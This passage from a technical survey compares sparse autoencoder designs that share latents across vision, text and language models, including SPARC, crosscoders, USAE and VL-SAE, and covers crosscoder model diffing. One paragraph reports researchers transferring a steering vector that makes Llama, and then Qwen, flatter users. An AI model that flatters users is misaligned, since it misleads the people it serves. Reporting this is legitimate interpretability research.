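The largest gap is for text. A loss of 0.565 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 57% for the right answer, compared with 61% for a loss of 0.490. Guessing gives 50%, so full SPARC loses more than a third of the improvement over guessing that a single text latent could provide. The gaps are smaller for the two image streams, and some might disappear with a different seed.

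So making latents agree across streams seems to make each one slightly worse at picking out a labeled concept. This is plausible, because a text latent that must also serve two image models cannot specialize in what captions express best. A comparison with USAE alone would not show this drop, because USAE's latents are much less informative than those of any SPARC version.

### The cost in reconstruction

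Using a shared set of latents also worsens each stream's reconstruction of its own activations. This can be measured by R², the share of a stream's variance that the reconstruction explains. R² is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the average vector, and negative for anything worse than that. The table shows the R² for each stream reconstructed from its own code, followed by the average over the six reconstructions of one stream from another's code.

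| Target | Global top-k | Local top-k | USAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP image, from itself | 0.663 | 0.732 | 0.506 |
| CLIP text, from itself | 0.725 | 0.874 | 0.616 |
| DINO, from itself | 0.690 | 0.069 | 0.111 |
| Average across streams | 0.513 | −0.590 | 0.292 |

Global top-k harms reconstruction most for text, leaving 27.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 12.6% for local top-k. This fits the selection rule, in which the two image streams outnumber the text.

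DINO shows the opposite pattern, scoring 0.690 under global top-k and 0.069 under local. Local top-k can still represent DINO. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained on five image encoders without text, DINO scored 0.648 under local top-k, close to its 0.678 under global. The low score seems to come from combining local selection with cross-reconstruction between photographs and captions. In the three-stream version, DINO's reconstruction from the caption's code has an R² of −4.485, which accounts for most of the negative average.

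The harm to self-reconstruction is more consistent on a second measure, the normalized error averaged over the three streams. In a series of smaller experiments by Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, global top-k raised this error by 0.030 to 0.060 for self-reconstruction and lowered it by 0.044 to 0.156 for cross-reconstruction, compared with local top-k.

This seems to conflict with the table, where the average self-reconstruction is better under global top-k because of DINO. But normalized error corrects for the length of each sample's vector, whereas R² adds up the errors over all samples before dividing. A few samples with long vectors and large errors can therefore greatly reduce R² without changing the average normalized error much. This may have happened with DINO, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

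Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues call the trade favorable because the gains are usually two to three times the losses. Better cross-reconstruction may well justify the losses for someone comparing DINO with CLIP, but it doesn't help someone who only wants to understand DINO.

The figures of 0.030 to 0.060 also understate how much sharing features worsens reconstruction. They compare global with local top-k when both use cross-reconstruction, which itself makes self-reconstruction worse. The difference from an ordinary autoencoder trained on one stream, which would measure the full effect of sharing, must be larger.

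### How the settings change the trade

The smaller experiments varied one or two settings at a time, starting from 4,096 latents, k = 64 and λ = 1. As the number of latents increased from 2,048 to 16,384, cross-reconstruction improved greatly under global top-k but got worse under local top-k, where the extra latents mostly helped to reconstruct each stream on its own.

Agreement between streams gets harder as the number of latents grows. If two streams each picked 64 latents at random, they would share an average of two when choosing from 2,048, but only 0.25 when choosing from 16,384. Trained streams agree more than random choice would predict, but local top-k still relies on training to align their selections across a larger set of latents, while global top-k makes every stream use the same ones.

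Raising k from 16 to 256 improved self-reconstruction under both rules, since more active latents can carry more information. Cross-reconstruction kept improving under global top-k, but under local top-k it improved at first and then declined. At k = 256, global top-k improved cross-reconstruction by 0.156 over local top-k and worsened self-reconstruction by less than 0.047, the best tradeoff of any k tested. However, people who want to interpret a code usually prefer a small k, because there are fewer latents to look at.

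Raising the loss weight λ past 1 gains almost nothing, and the dead-latent counts and text probes suggest that even going from 0 to 1 has a noticeable downside. A user who mainly needs common numbering might reasonably choose a value between 0 and 1, or leave out cross-reconstruction and accept a Jaccard score of 0.73.

The advantage of global top-k also depends on stable training. A learning rate of 0.0001 gave the lowest errors. At 0.001 or above, training became unstable and the advantage disappeared. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tuned this rate for SPARC and then used it for USAE, which may have needed a different one.

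### From three encoders to ten

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also trained on ten encoders, five for images and five for text, and on several subsets. The kind of stream seems to affect reconstruction more than the number of streams. CLIP's image stream had a self-reconstruction R² of 0.663 with three streams, 0.698 with five image encoders, and 0.563 with all ten encoders.

The next table compares training on the five encoders of one kind with training on all ten. The numbers are each stream's R² when it reconstructs itself.

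| Encoder | Global, five of the same kind | Global, all ten | USAE, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP image | 0.698 | 0.563 | 0.335 |
| SigLIP image | 0.653 | 0.511 | 0.469 |
| DINO | 0.678 | 0.376 | 0.011 |
| Swin (image) | 0.580 | 0.445 | 0.061 |
| ViT (image) | 0.651 | 0.492 | 0.039 |
| CLIP text | 0.813 | 0.786 | 0.359 |
| SigLIP text | 0.743 | 0.704 | 0.455 |
| E5 (text) | 0.784 | 0.715 | 0.794 |
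| GTE (text) | 0.800 | 0.734 | 0.824 |
| Qwen (text) | 0.819 | 0.788 | 0.558 |

Every stream does worse when image and text streams are combined, but the image streams lose 0.17 on average and the text streams only 0.05. DINO loses the most, 0.30. The image streams may lose more because a photograph contains much that its caption leaves out, and they must share 64 latents with five text encoders. The text streams may also have larger pre-activations and dominate the sums. The remedy would be a larger k in the first case and rescaling in the second, but the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

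Cross-reconstruction has a similar asymmetry. With ten streams, CLIP's image code explains 45% of the variance in CLIP's text vectors, while the text code explains 29% of the variance in the image vectors.

Global top-k fails outright in one case, when the three image encoders are DINO, Swin and ViT. The R² for reconstructing Swin from itself is −1.574, so the squared error is more than two and a half times that of predicting the average vector. On the same stream, USAE scores 0.153 and local top-k scores −9.542. With more encoders, global top-k's R² for Swin rises to 0.580 (five encoders) and 0.445 (ten), so the method can represent Swin. Only repeated runs could show how often the failure occurs.

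USAE also beats global top-k on some streams. When SigLIP's image and text encoders are the only two streams, USAE explains 59% of the variance in the image vectors from their own code, compared with 49% for global top-k. Reconstructing the image vectors from the text code gives 50% for USAE and 39% for global top-k. Local top-k explains 70% on the image stream by itself, so global top-k's shared selection lowers explained variance by 21 points here.

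The other streams where USAE does better than global top-k are the text models E5 and GTE. With only three text encoders, USAE scores 0.834 on E5 and 0.858 on GTE, compared with 0.805 and 0.823 for global top-k. Its lead grows with all ten encoders.

This second result is hard to take at face value, because it would mean that a photograph predicts the exact embedding of its caption almost as well as the caption does. With ten streams, USAE reconstructs E5's vectors with an R² of 0.794 from E5's own code and 0.790 from DINO's, although DINO has processed only the photograph. The other sources all give values between these two.

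USAE may instead be producing nearly the same vector for every caption. A constant output can't score above zero under the published formula, but it could score highly if the calculation did not fully subtract the average and E5's vectors are all close to one another. In that case, USAE's lead on E5 and GTE would mean little, and global top-k's scores on those streams would be less impressive too.

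### An independent test

Nearly all the evidence on global top-k comes from the team that proposed it. An exception is *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026), which compares SPARC, as a baseline, with a new method. The comparison used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and three image encoders (ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2). Because SPARC was the baseline, Zhu and Luo may have tuned it less than their own method.

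Their results confirm one half of the trade-off. When reconstructing one model from another's code, SPARC had an average R² of 0.41, about twice USAE's 0.20. USAE did better at self-reconstruction, with 0.61 to SPARC's 0.55. In SPARC's own three-stream experiment, however, USAE averaged only 0.41 on self-reconstruction and SPARC 0.69, so USAE's weakness in that experiment may be partly due to the data, the choice of encoders or the training settings.

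Zhu and Luo also trained an ordinary autoencoder for each model, which gives a baseline for the full effect of sharing on reconstruction. These autoencoders explained 71% of the variance. SPARC raises the unexplained variance from 29% to 45%, an increase of roughly half.

SPARC's reconstructions apparently preserve what kind of thing a photograph shows but lose much of what distinguishes it from similar photographs. Zhu and Luo trained classifiers on the reconstructed vectors, and those trained on SPARC's identified the right class for 78% of images, compared with 72% for USAE's and 76% for the original vectors after a random projection. They also trained a linear layer to match vectors of the same photograph across models. It ranked the right photograph first 96% of the time with the projected originals and 91% with USAE, but only 47% with SPARC. SPARC did better than the other two at finding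 another photograph of the same class.

SPARC encodes the models together in training, but it is unclear whether Zhu and Luo did the same or encoded them separately. Separate encoding could have contributed to the low figure. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in crosscoders, which sum their encoders' outputs into a single code. Individual encoders used alone could not, in general, reconstruct one stream from another. The effect may be weaker in SPARC, which sums pre-activations only to choose the latents.

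Other comparisons from 2026 add little evidence about global top-k. Lee and colleagues, for example, tested two alignment penalties and a post-hoc matching method on CLIP, but left global top-k out of their main comparison. SPARC's own retrieval and segmentation tests mostly favor global over local top-k, but they use models from the same single-seed training runs as the other results.

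## What changes when all inputs share a single code?

SPARC makes its streams use the same latents, but each stream still sets its own values. A stricter design gives all the streams one code. Each latent then has a single value for a photograph, its caption and any other version of the same content, and the streams differ only in how their decoders turn the code back into activations.

### Joint sparse coding

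Researchers tried this on images and text well before they applied autoencoders to the insides of language models. Cha, Gwon and Kung (2015), in *Multimodal Sparse Representation Learning and Applications*, stacked the vectors of two modalities into one long vector x and searched for a sparse code z that reconstructed all of it:

minimize ‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σⱼ |z[j]|

Each modality's part was divided by the square root of its length so that the longer vector would not dominate. Each column of D has an image part and a text part, so splitting D in two gives each modality its own decoder directions for the same code. There is no encoder, so every new input requires solving the minimization again.

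A user who has only the text can solve for a code with the text half of D. Ideally this code would equal the joint code, but Cha and colleagues doubted that it would. They had borrowed the method from work on sharpening images, where the blurred and sharp versions come from the same source. A picture and a text are related only in meaning, so the codes are less likely to match.

Joint training still helped when one modality was missing. On 2,866 Wikipedia articles in ten categories, a classifier that used only the code of an article's picture was 16.9% accurate when the dictionary was learned from pictures alone, and 21.3% accurate when it was learned from pictures and text together. When the classifier used only the text's code, joint training raised accuracy from 61.9% to 66.4%. On new video clips with sound, event recognition was 71% accurate with either the joint code or two separate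 codes placed side by side, but the joint code was half as long.

### The crosscoder

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, replaced the minimization with one encoder per stream. Their design, which they developed at the AI company Anthropic, adds up the encoders' outputs to get a single code:

z = ReLU(Σₛ Eₛxₛ + c)

x̂ₛ = Dₛz + bₛ

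L = Σₛ ‖xₛ − x̂ₛ‖² + λ Σⱼ z[j] (Σₛ ‖Dₛ[j]‖)

Here c is an offset with one number per latent, and Dₛ[j] is the decoder direction of latent j in stream s. The last term is an L1 penalty that weights each latent's value by the total length of its decoder directions.

Because of this weighting, halving a latent's value and doubling the lengths of its directions leaves the penalty unchanged, so the directions don't need to be fixed at length one. A latent can have a long direction in one stream and a short one in another.

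Because the penalty adds up the lengths of a latent's directions, merging two private latents into a shared one may not reduce it. Suppose a shared latent has the value 3 and a direction of length 1 in each of two streams. Its penalty is λ × 3 × (1 + 1) = 6λ. Two private latents with the value 3, each with a direction of length 1 in only one stream, would also have a total penalty of 6λ. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, the shared latent's penalty would be only λ × 3 × √2, or about 4.2λ, so merging would reduce it. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum partly because it makes the loss comparable with that of separate autoencoders. They note that the other version gives a better tradeoff between reconstruction error and the number of active latents.

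### One code for all the layers of a model

The streams can also be the layers of one language model. Each layer adds its output to a running vector that later layers build on, so a concept computed early may remain in that vector for many layers. If each layer had its own autoencoder, each autoencoder would represent that concept again. Paired data is easy to get because every text passes through all the layers.

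Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all 18 layers of a model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders, one per layer. They normalized each layer's activations so that all layers contributed comparably. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. But each of its latents needs an encoder row and a decoder direction for every layer, and at large budgets it took about twice as much computation as the separate autoencoders to reach the same loss. The crosscoder's description of the whole model was far shorter, because a concept that persists across layers needs only one active latent.

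Separate decoders mattered in this experiment because the decoder direction of a typical latent changed substantially from layer to layer, even where its decoder norm stayed large. A single decoder for all layers would split such a latent into several, whereas a crosscoder identifies a feature by the samples on which it is active.

A latent in a shared code can depend mainly on a few of the input streams. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight layers of each of four language models. The latents' decoder directions had similar lengths at all eight layers, which suggests features that span the model. To test this, they set the activations to zero one layer at a time and measured the relative change in each latent's value. They divided the sum of the eight changes by the largest one, so a latent scores 8 if all layers matter equally and 1 if only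 one matters. For example, a latent whose value changes by 80% when one layer is removed, by 40% for another, and by 5% for each of the other six scores 1.5 / 0.8, or about 1.9. The average latent scored about 2.

The encoder thus takes most of a latent's value from one or two layers, and the decoders use that value to predict the other layers. This isn't necessarily a fault, since neighboring layers contain much of the same information and it is efficient to use the layer where a feature is clearest. But Demou and colleagues found that low-scoring latents tended to respond to digits or punctuation, while high-scoring ones responded to things like US states or words of advocacy. Their crosscoders also reconstructed activations worse than separate autoencoders on all four models, and the crosscoders' latents were worse for classifying text on three. These comparisons probably favor the separate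 autoencoders, which seem to have had 16,384 latents for each layer, while the crosscoder had 16,384 in total.

Randomly hiding layers from the encoder during training did not solve the problem by itself. It roughly doubled the score only when Demou and colleagues also tied the weights of different layers. The same problem could arise with photographs and captions, where a latent could get its value almost entirely from the photograph and still contribute to both reconstructions.

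### One code compared with one support

Recent crosscoders are even closer to SPARC, because they use a top-k rule instead of the L1 penalty. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) averages the two models' pre-activations and applies BatchTopK to the result. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) gives the same rule as an equation. Averaging instead of adding divides every total by the number of streams, so the largest totals stay the largest.

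Suppose SPARC and a crosscoder have the same encoders and both use plain TopK. They then compute the same sums H and choose the same index set I. They differ in the values they keep for each j in I:

Global top-k: zₛ[j] = max(0, hₛ[j])

Crosscoder: z[j] = max(0, H[j])

In the earlier worked example, SPARC and the crosscoder both choose latents 1 and 3. SPARC gives the image the code (3.0, 0, 2.0, 0, 0, 0) and the text the code (0.4, 0, 1.8, 0, 0, 0), whereas the crosscoder gives both inputs the same code, (3.4, 0, 3.8, 0, 0, 0).

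Merging the values also prevents the mismatches that ReLU causes in SPARC. A crosscoder adds the streams' pre-activations before applying ReLU, so pre-activations of 4.0 and −0.3 give a latent the value 3.7 for both streams. Both streams therefore always have the same active latents, although a latent has no effect on a stream where its decoder vector is zero.

Every decoder works from the same code, so a separate cross-reconstruction loss is unnecessary. Training takes one encoder pass and one decoder pass per stream, or 20 passes for ten streams. However, the code depends on every stream, so as with global top-k, one stream alone may not be able to predict another even when the loss is low.

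TopK also clearly favors merging two private latents into one shared latent, while the summed L1 penalty does not. The shared latent takes up one of the k places instead of two, but under L1 it incurs the same penalty as two private latents with the same values.

### A concept that is strong in one stream and weak in the other

A single latent value works well for both inputs if a concept is always four times as strong in the image as in the caption. Suppose the concept has a strength of 4 in the image and 1 in the caption for one sample, and 8 and 2 for another. If the decoder direction has length 1 for the image and 0.25 for the caption, latent values of 4 and 8 reconstruct both inputs exactly.

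A single code becomes a problem when the ratio changes from sample to sample. In the table, one sample is a close-up of a cat with a caption that also lists many other objects, and the other is a distant cat with the caption "a cat". If only one latent represents cats, the best fit gives it directions of equal length in the two streams and the same value for both samples.

| Sample | Strength in image | Strength in caption | Shared value | Reconstructed strengths |
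|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up, long caption | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Distant cat, short caption | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 |

Each strength is off by 1.5, so the squared errors add up to 9, or 26% of the total squared strength of 34. The code also no longer distinguishes the two samples. In general, if a latent has directions of length p in the image and q in the text, a single value z reconstructs strengths of zp and zq. Their ratio is always p/q, so one latent can fit every sample exactly only if the ratio of image strength to text strength is the same in every sample.

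A crosscoder can avoid the error by learning two cat latents, one with decoder directions of length 4 and 1 and the other with 1 and 4. Each sample then needs only one active latent, but neither latent represents cats in general. Global top-k can keep a single cat latent, with activations of 4 and 1 for the first sample and 1 and 4 for the second. This preserves the differences in strength that Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues wanted to compare between models, whereas a crosscoder's decoder lengths show only the overall balance between the streams.

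SPARC gives each stream its own code, but its cross-reconstruction loss removes some of this freedom. SPARC fixes every decoder direction at length one, so the loss penalizes even a constant four-to-one ratio between streams' values, which a crosscoder can represent without error. At a high loss weight, SPARC can therefore constrain values more tightly than a crosscoder does.

In return, the single code offers a compact description and a common scale. Jiralerspong and Bricken used the common scale to translate a vector from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen3 8B, a language model with a different architecture. The two models split text into different pieces, so the researchers first had to match up stretches of text to get paired data. The vector makes Llama flatter its users when added to its activations. They found the shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to this vector, and averaged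 the same latents' directions in Qwen, weighted by similarity. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter users in much the same way.

The original vector had a cosine similarity of at most 0.38 with any latent's direction, so the crosscoder had not learned it as a latent. The translation mainly requires corresponding latents to have the same number in both models, which global top-k also provides. But a crosscoder's decoder lengths also show how much of a direction in one model corresponds to a given amount in the other.

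A missing stream is a bigger problem for a crosscoder than for SPARC. Without the photograph, latent 1 in the earlier example falls from 3.4 to 0.4, so the decoders receive about an eighth as much from it. This may partly explain why crosscoder encoders did badly alone in the tests by Dhimoila and colleagues.

### The universal sparse autoencoder

The universal sparse autoencoder (USAE), which Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues introduced in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, is built so that each encoder works alone. At each training step, the encoder of a randomly chosen model i produces the code that every model j's decoder uses:

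z = TopK(Eᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ))

x̂ⱼ = Dⱼz

L = Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − x̂ⱼ‖

The step then updates only the encoder and decoder of model i. If i is DINO, the loss includes the error in reconstructing SigLIP's activations. SigLIP's decoder doesn't change, so DINO's encoder has to learn to produce codes that decoder can already use. On another step the roles reverse, and over time the encoders should converge on similar codes.

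Thasarathan and colleagues trained a USAE with 6,144 latents on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT, an image classifier. They used ImageNet photographs and treated each small patch as a sample, so they resized DINOv2's grid of patches to match the other two. They also put the models' activations on a common scale, using the mean and standard deviation of 1,000 samples.

The USAE explained 77% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, 61% in SigLIP's and 59% in ViT's. Separate autoencoders explained about 80%, 70% and 70%, so sharing a code lowered the variance explained by about 3 to 11 points. Each model's code also reconstructed the other two models' activations better than predicting their average would. USAE scored much worse as a baseline in the SPARC experiments, which also included captions.

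### Do the encoders agree?

Thasarathan and colleagues first counted how often each latent fired (exceeded a threshold) in each of the three models. They summarized the counts with an entropy score, which is 1 if a latent fires equally often in all three models and 0 if it fires in only one. More than 1,000 latents scored at or near 1, and a second group scored around 0.6. A latent that fires equally often in two models and never in the third scores log 2 / log 3 ≈ 0.63, so the second group probably consists largely of latents that two of the models share.

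The second measure counts co-fires, patches on which a latent fires in all three models at once. It is needed because equal counts don't show that the models agree. A latent could fire on 1,000 patches in each model without ever firing on the same patch. For roughly the 100 most important latents, between 50% and 80% of fires were co-fires. Across all latents, only 34% of fires in SigLIP, 33% in ViT and 27% in DINOv2 were co-fires.

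The method allows the encoders to produce different codes for the same input, because each applies TopK to its own pre-activations and the loss never compares their codes. Suppose latents 5 and 279 have the same direction as each other in every decoder. DINO's encoder could use latent 5 for cats and SigLIP's could use latent 279 without changing any reconstruction. Adding the pre-activations first, as SPARC and crosscoders do, would force a common choice of latents. The encoders also receive different information. If DINO represents the slope of a floor and ViT does not, ViT's encoder lacks the information to determine when the slope latent should be active.

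A USAE uses one code at each training step, but a user who encodes the same photograph with each model gets one code per model. Whether these codes agree depends on how well training worked.

| | Global top-k | Crosscoder | USAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for choosing latents | Sum over all streams | Sum over all streams | One stream |
| Values for the same content | Separate for each stream | One for all streams | Separate for each encoder |
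| Same support in every stream | Unless ReLU removes a latent | Always | Not guaranteed |
| Encoding one stream alone | Differs from training | Differs from training | Same as training |
| Passes per step with ten streams | 110 | 20 | 11 |

Thasarathan and colleagues also report that important latents are more widely shared. They measure importance by a latent's energy, the squared length of its decoder direction multiplied by its average value. The correlation between energy and number of co-fires was 0.63 overall and 0.89 among latents with at least 1,000 co-fires. Part of this correlation is probably automatic, because a latent that fires more often tends to have a higher average value and more chances to co-fire. The high co-firing proportions of the top 100 latents are better evidence, because firing often does not by itself raise a proportion.

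Thasarathan and colleagues then compared the USAE's decoder directions with those of separately trained autoencoders, using the best one-to-one matching. For ViT, 38% of latents had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, compared with 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. They suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. It might, but Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched latents even between language-model autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Comparing two separately trained autoencoders for the same vision model would have shown how many mismatches to expect without joint training.

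Because every encoder works alone, a USAE also makes it possible to see what one latent responds to in each model. Thasarathan and colleagues call their method coordinated activation maximization. For each model, it starts from an image and repeatedly changes it to increase the value that the model's encoder gives to a chosen latent k:

maximize zₖ(x) − λR(x)

The term R(x) keeps the result looking like a natural image instead of noise. This gives one synthetic image per model for each latent. For latents representing curves, crosses and keypads, the models' images showed recognizable versions of the same thing. But DINOv2's patterns were larger than the other models' for several simple shapes and textures, and some models' images for a latent that responds to brown grass included birds. The examples are a selection, so they show that latents can correspond across models but not how often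 they do.

### One encoder and two decoders

*VL-SAE* ties codes together in another way, by giving images and text the same encoder. Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VL-SAE*, designed it for models such as CLIP, which already place images and text in a common space. Each latent has a weight vector w, and its pre-activation depends on the distance between w and the input after scaling both to length one:

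h = 2 − ‖x/‖x‖ − w/‖w‖‖ = 2 − √(2 − 2cos(x, w))

TopK then keeps the 256 largest values. Images and text have separate decoders, so the same cat latent can have a different direction in each. This removes one likely cause of the modality split.

Shen and colleagues chose distance because, by the triangle inequality, a latent's pre-activations for a photograph and its caption cannot differ by more than the distance between the two inputs' scaled vectors. Cosine similarity gives the same guarantee, although they argue that it does not. The difference between cos(x, w) and cos(y, w) is the dot product of a unit vector with the difference between the scaled x and y, so it cannot exceed the length of that difference. Since h always rises with the cosine, TopK would also select the same latents under either measure with the same weights. Any advantage of distance must therefore come from the values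 it assigns and their effect on training.

The guarantee is also weak for vectors that are far apart. If a photograph and its caption have a cosine similarity of 0.2, their pre-activations can differ by up to 1.26 on a scale from 0 to 2. Even a small difference can change which latents are in the top 256.

The design seems to help. Shen and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the images that most strongly activate a latent, did the same for the texts, and measured the cosine similarity between the two averages. For the largest OpenCLIP model, an open version of CLIP, this similarity was 0.189 with an ordinary shared autoencoder, 0.202 with the distance-based encoder, and 0.213 when separate decoders were added. The similarity between images and texts of different latents fell from 0.169 to 0.115. Ten people compared 100 latents from each method and preferred VL-SAE's about 66% of the time,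 an ordinary shared autoencoder's 34%, and those of two separate autoencoders less than 1%.

These tests examine each latent's strongest images and texts, so they don't show how often a photograph and its own caption activate the same latents. For CLIP-like models, the training loss adds the error of reconstructing each image from its own code to the error of reconstructing each text from its own code. It doesn't compare the two codes, and relies on CLIP's existing alignment to make them similar.

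Image classification gives a more direct test. Shen and colleagues added the similarity between the image's code and the class name's code to CLIP's usual similarity score. Average accuracy over 14 datasets rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points across four models, but they chose the best-performing weight for the added term separately on each dataset. With one fixed weight for all datasets, the gain was 0.2 points on one model and 0.3 on another.

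## What happens to features that only one input contains?

Under global top-k, shared features can outrank a private feature, such as a year that appears only in the caption, and keep it from being selected, as happened to latent 2 in the earlier worked example. If the private feature is selected, it takes up a place in every stream, including those where it has nothing to reconstruct.

### What a private feature costs under global top-k

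Suppose there are three streams, one for text and two for images, with pre-activations on the same scale. A latent for a shared feature has a pre-activation of 0.8 in each stream, so its sum is 2.4. A private latent, for something only the caption contains, has a pre-activation of 2.0 in the text stream and zero in both image streams, so its sum is 2.0. Global top-k ranks the shared latent higher, although the private one is two and a half times as strong in the text stream. With M streams, a private latent must be M times as strong as a shared one to have the same sum.

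Ranking the two latents by how much they reduce reconstruction error would reverse their order. If the decoder directions are orthogonal and have length one, keeping a latent with value v lowers the squared error by v². The shared latent lowers the total by 3 × 0.8² = 1.92, and the private one by 2.0² = 4.0. Selecting latents by the sum of their squared pre-activations, after setting negative ones to zero, would keep the private latent here. A private latent would then need to be only √M times as strong as a shared one to rank equally.

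When a private latent is selected, it takes up one of the k places in every stream but is zero in all but one. If k is 64 and each of three streams has 10 private features, these fill 30 places and leave 34 for shared features. Each stream then has 34 + 10 = 44 useful latents and 20 that are zero. With ten streams and five private features each, private features fill 50 places and leave 14 for shared features, so each stream has only 19 useful latents.

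### Why joint training favors shared features

Crosscoders have a similar bias toward shared features, although a latent's decoder vector can shrink to zero in a stream that doesn't need it. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, traces this bias to the loss. Suppose a latent lowers a model's error by 5 and adds 2 to the L1 penalty. It lowers the total loss by 3 if it does this in one model and by 6 if it does this in two. When latents are scarce, using them for shared features therefore reduces the loss more.

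Replacing the penalty with a top-k rule doesn't remove the bias toward shared latents. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give the example of a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each of two models. Its total benefit of 1.2 exceeds that of a private latent that lowers the loss by 1.0 in only one model.

The bias also affects the private latents that survive. In real models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that private latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to seemingly unrelated things. In synthetic data, the two kinds fired about equally often with 4,096 latents for 450 true features, but private latents fired more often with 1,024 latents for 700 features. When there are fewer latents per feature, a private latent probably has to combine several features to be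 worth including.

### Reading private features from decoder lengths

In a crosscoder, the relative decoder norm compares the lengths of latent j's decoder directions in models A and B:

R[j] = ‖D_B[j]‖ / (‖D_A[j]‖ + ‖D_B[j]‖)

A value near 0.5 means the latent contributes about equally to both models. Values near 0 and 1 mean it is private to A and B, respectively. Lindsey and colleagues applied this to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model that Anthropic fine-tuned (trained further) to produce it. The values formed three clear clusters. Of a million latents, four to five thousand were private to each model, though most of these had no obvious interpretation.

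Minder and colleagues use a variant that divides the difference in lengths by the larger length:

Δ[j] = ½ (1 + (‖D_B[j]‖ − ‖D_A[j]‖) / max(‖D_A[j]‖, ‖D_B[j]‖))

The two versions agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between. If the lengths are 0.2 and 1, R is 0.83 and Δ is 0.9, so a cutoff from one paper can't be carried over to another without converting it.

With more than two models, one can compute each model's share of the total length for each latent. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this for a small "student" language model before and after training on a "teacher" model's feedback, and for the teacher itself. The trained student's share was more than half for none of the latents, and the shares of two larger teachers were more than half for only 42 and 30 latents. But Yu and colleagues point out that the joint code can't show which model's activations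 made a latent fire, a problem that also arose with the layers of a single model.

The measure doesn't work for SPARC because every decoder direction has length one, so R is always 0.5. One would have to compare the latent's average values in the two streams instead.

### Shared features that look private

Minder and colleagues showed that a direction of length zero is often not good evidence that a model lacks a feature. They compared the base and chat-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They trained one crosscoder with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK, both on the middle layer and with 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active at a time. They called a latent chat-only if its Δ was at least 0.9. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134.

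Most of the 3,176 were products of the penalty, which can make a shared feature look private in two ways. Minder and colleagues call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength s in a model and the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength y. Its part of the loss is

(s − y)² + λy

For a feature of strength s, the best reconstructed strength y is s − λ/2, or zero if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 2, a feature with strength 3 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model is reconstructed with strengths of 2 and 0. The latent looks private to the chat model, although the base model has the feature at almost a third of the strength. The lost 0.9 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

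The other is latent decoupling, where other latents reconstruct the feature in the base model. Suppose a concept has the same direction and strength in both models. It appears in both on 60 samples, only in the chat model on 30, and only in the base model on 10. An interpretable solution would have three latents, one for each case. But training could instead produce two, a chat-only latent that fires on 90 samples and a base-only latent that fires on 70.

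| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, in units of λ | 60 × 2 + 30 + 10 = 160 | 90 + 70 = 160 |
| Places used under top-k | 60 + 30 + 10 = 100 | 90 + 70 = 160 |

As before, top-k favors sharing, unlike the L1 penalty. The two-latent solution also frees a latent for something else. Gemma's L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, so some of them may reflect real differences in how the models use a concept. In other pairs, the contexts overlapped substantially. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no comparable pairs.

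To find the false cases, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes what a chat-only latent adds to the chat model's reconstruction and finds the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimizes Σ ‖β z[j] D_chat[j] − x_base‖²

The sum runs over samples. β_chat is calculated the same way from the chat model's activations. The ratio ν = β_base / β_chat is near 0 for a private feature and near 1 for one that is equally present in both models. For example, if a latent has the same value whenever it fires, and the base model contains the feature at full strength on 70% of those samples, then ν is 0.7.

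Replacing the activations in this calculation shows what went wrong. The cause is complete shrinkage if the latent fits the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and latent decoupling if it fits the crosscoder's reconstruction of those activations.

The table gives the results for five pairs of models. "Private" means a Δ of at least 0.9, and "false" means a ratio above 0.6. The last two columns show the number of latents that pass a strict version of the test, with a threshold of 0.2.

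| Models compared | L1: private | L1: false | BatchTopK: private | BatchTopK: false | L1: pass strict test | BatchTopK: pass strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% | 13 | 301 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% | 234 | 382 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% | 24 | 137 |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none | 7 | 13 |
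| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

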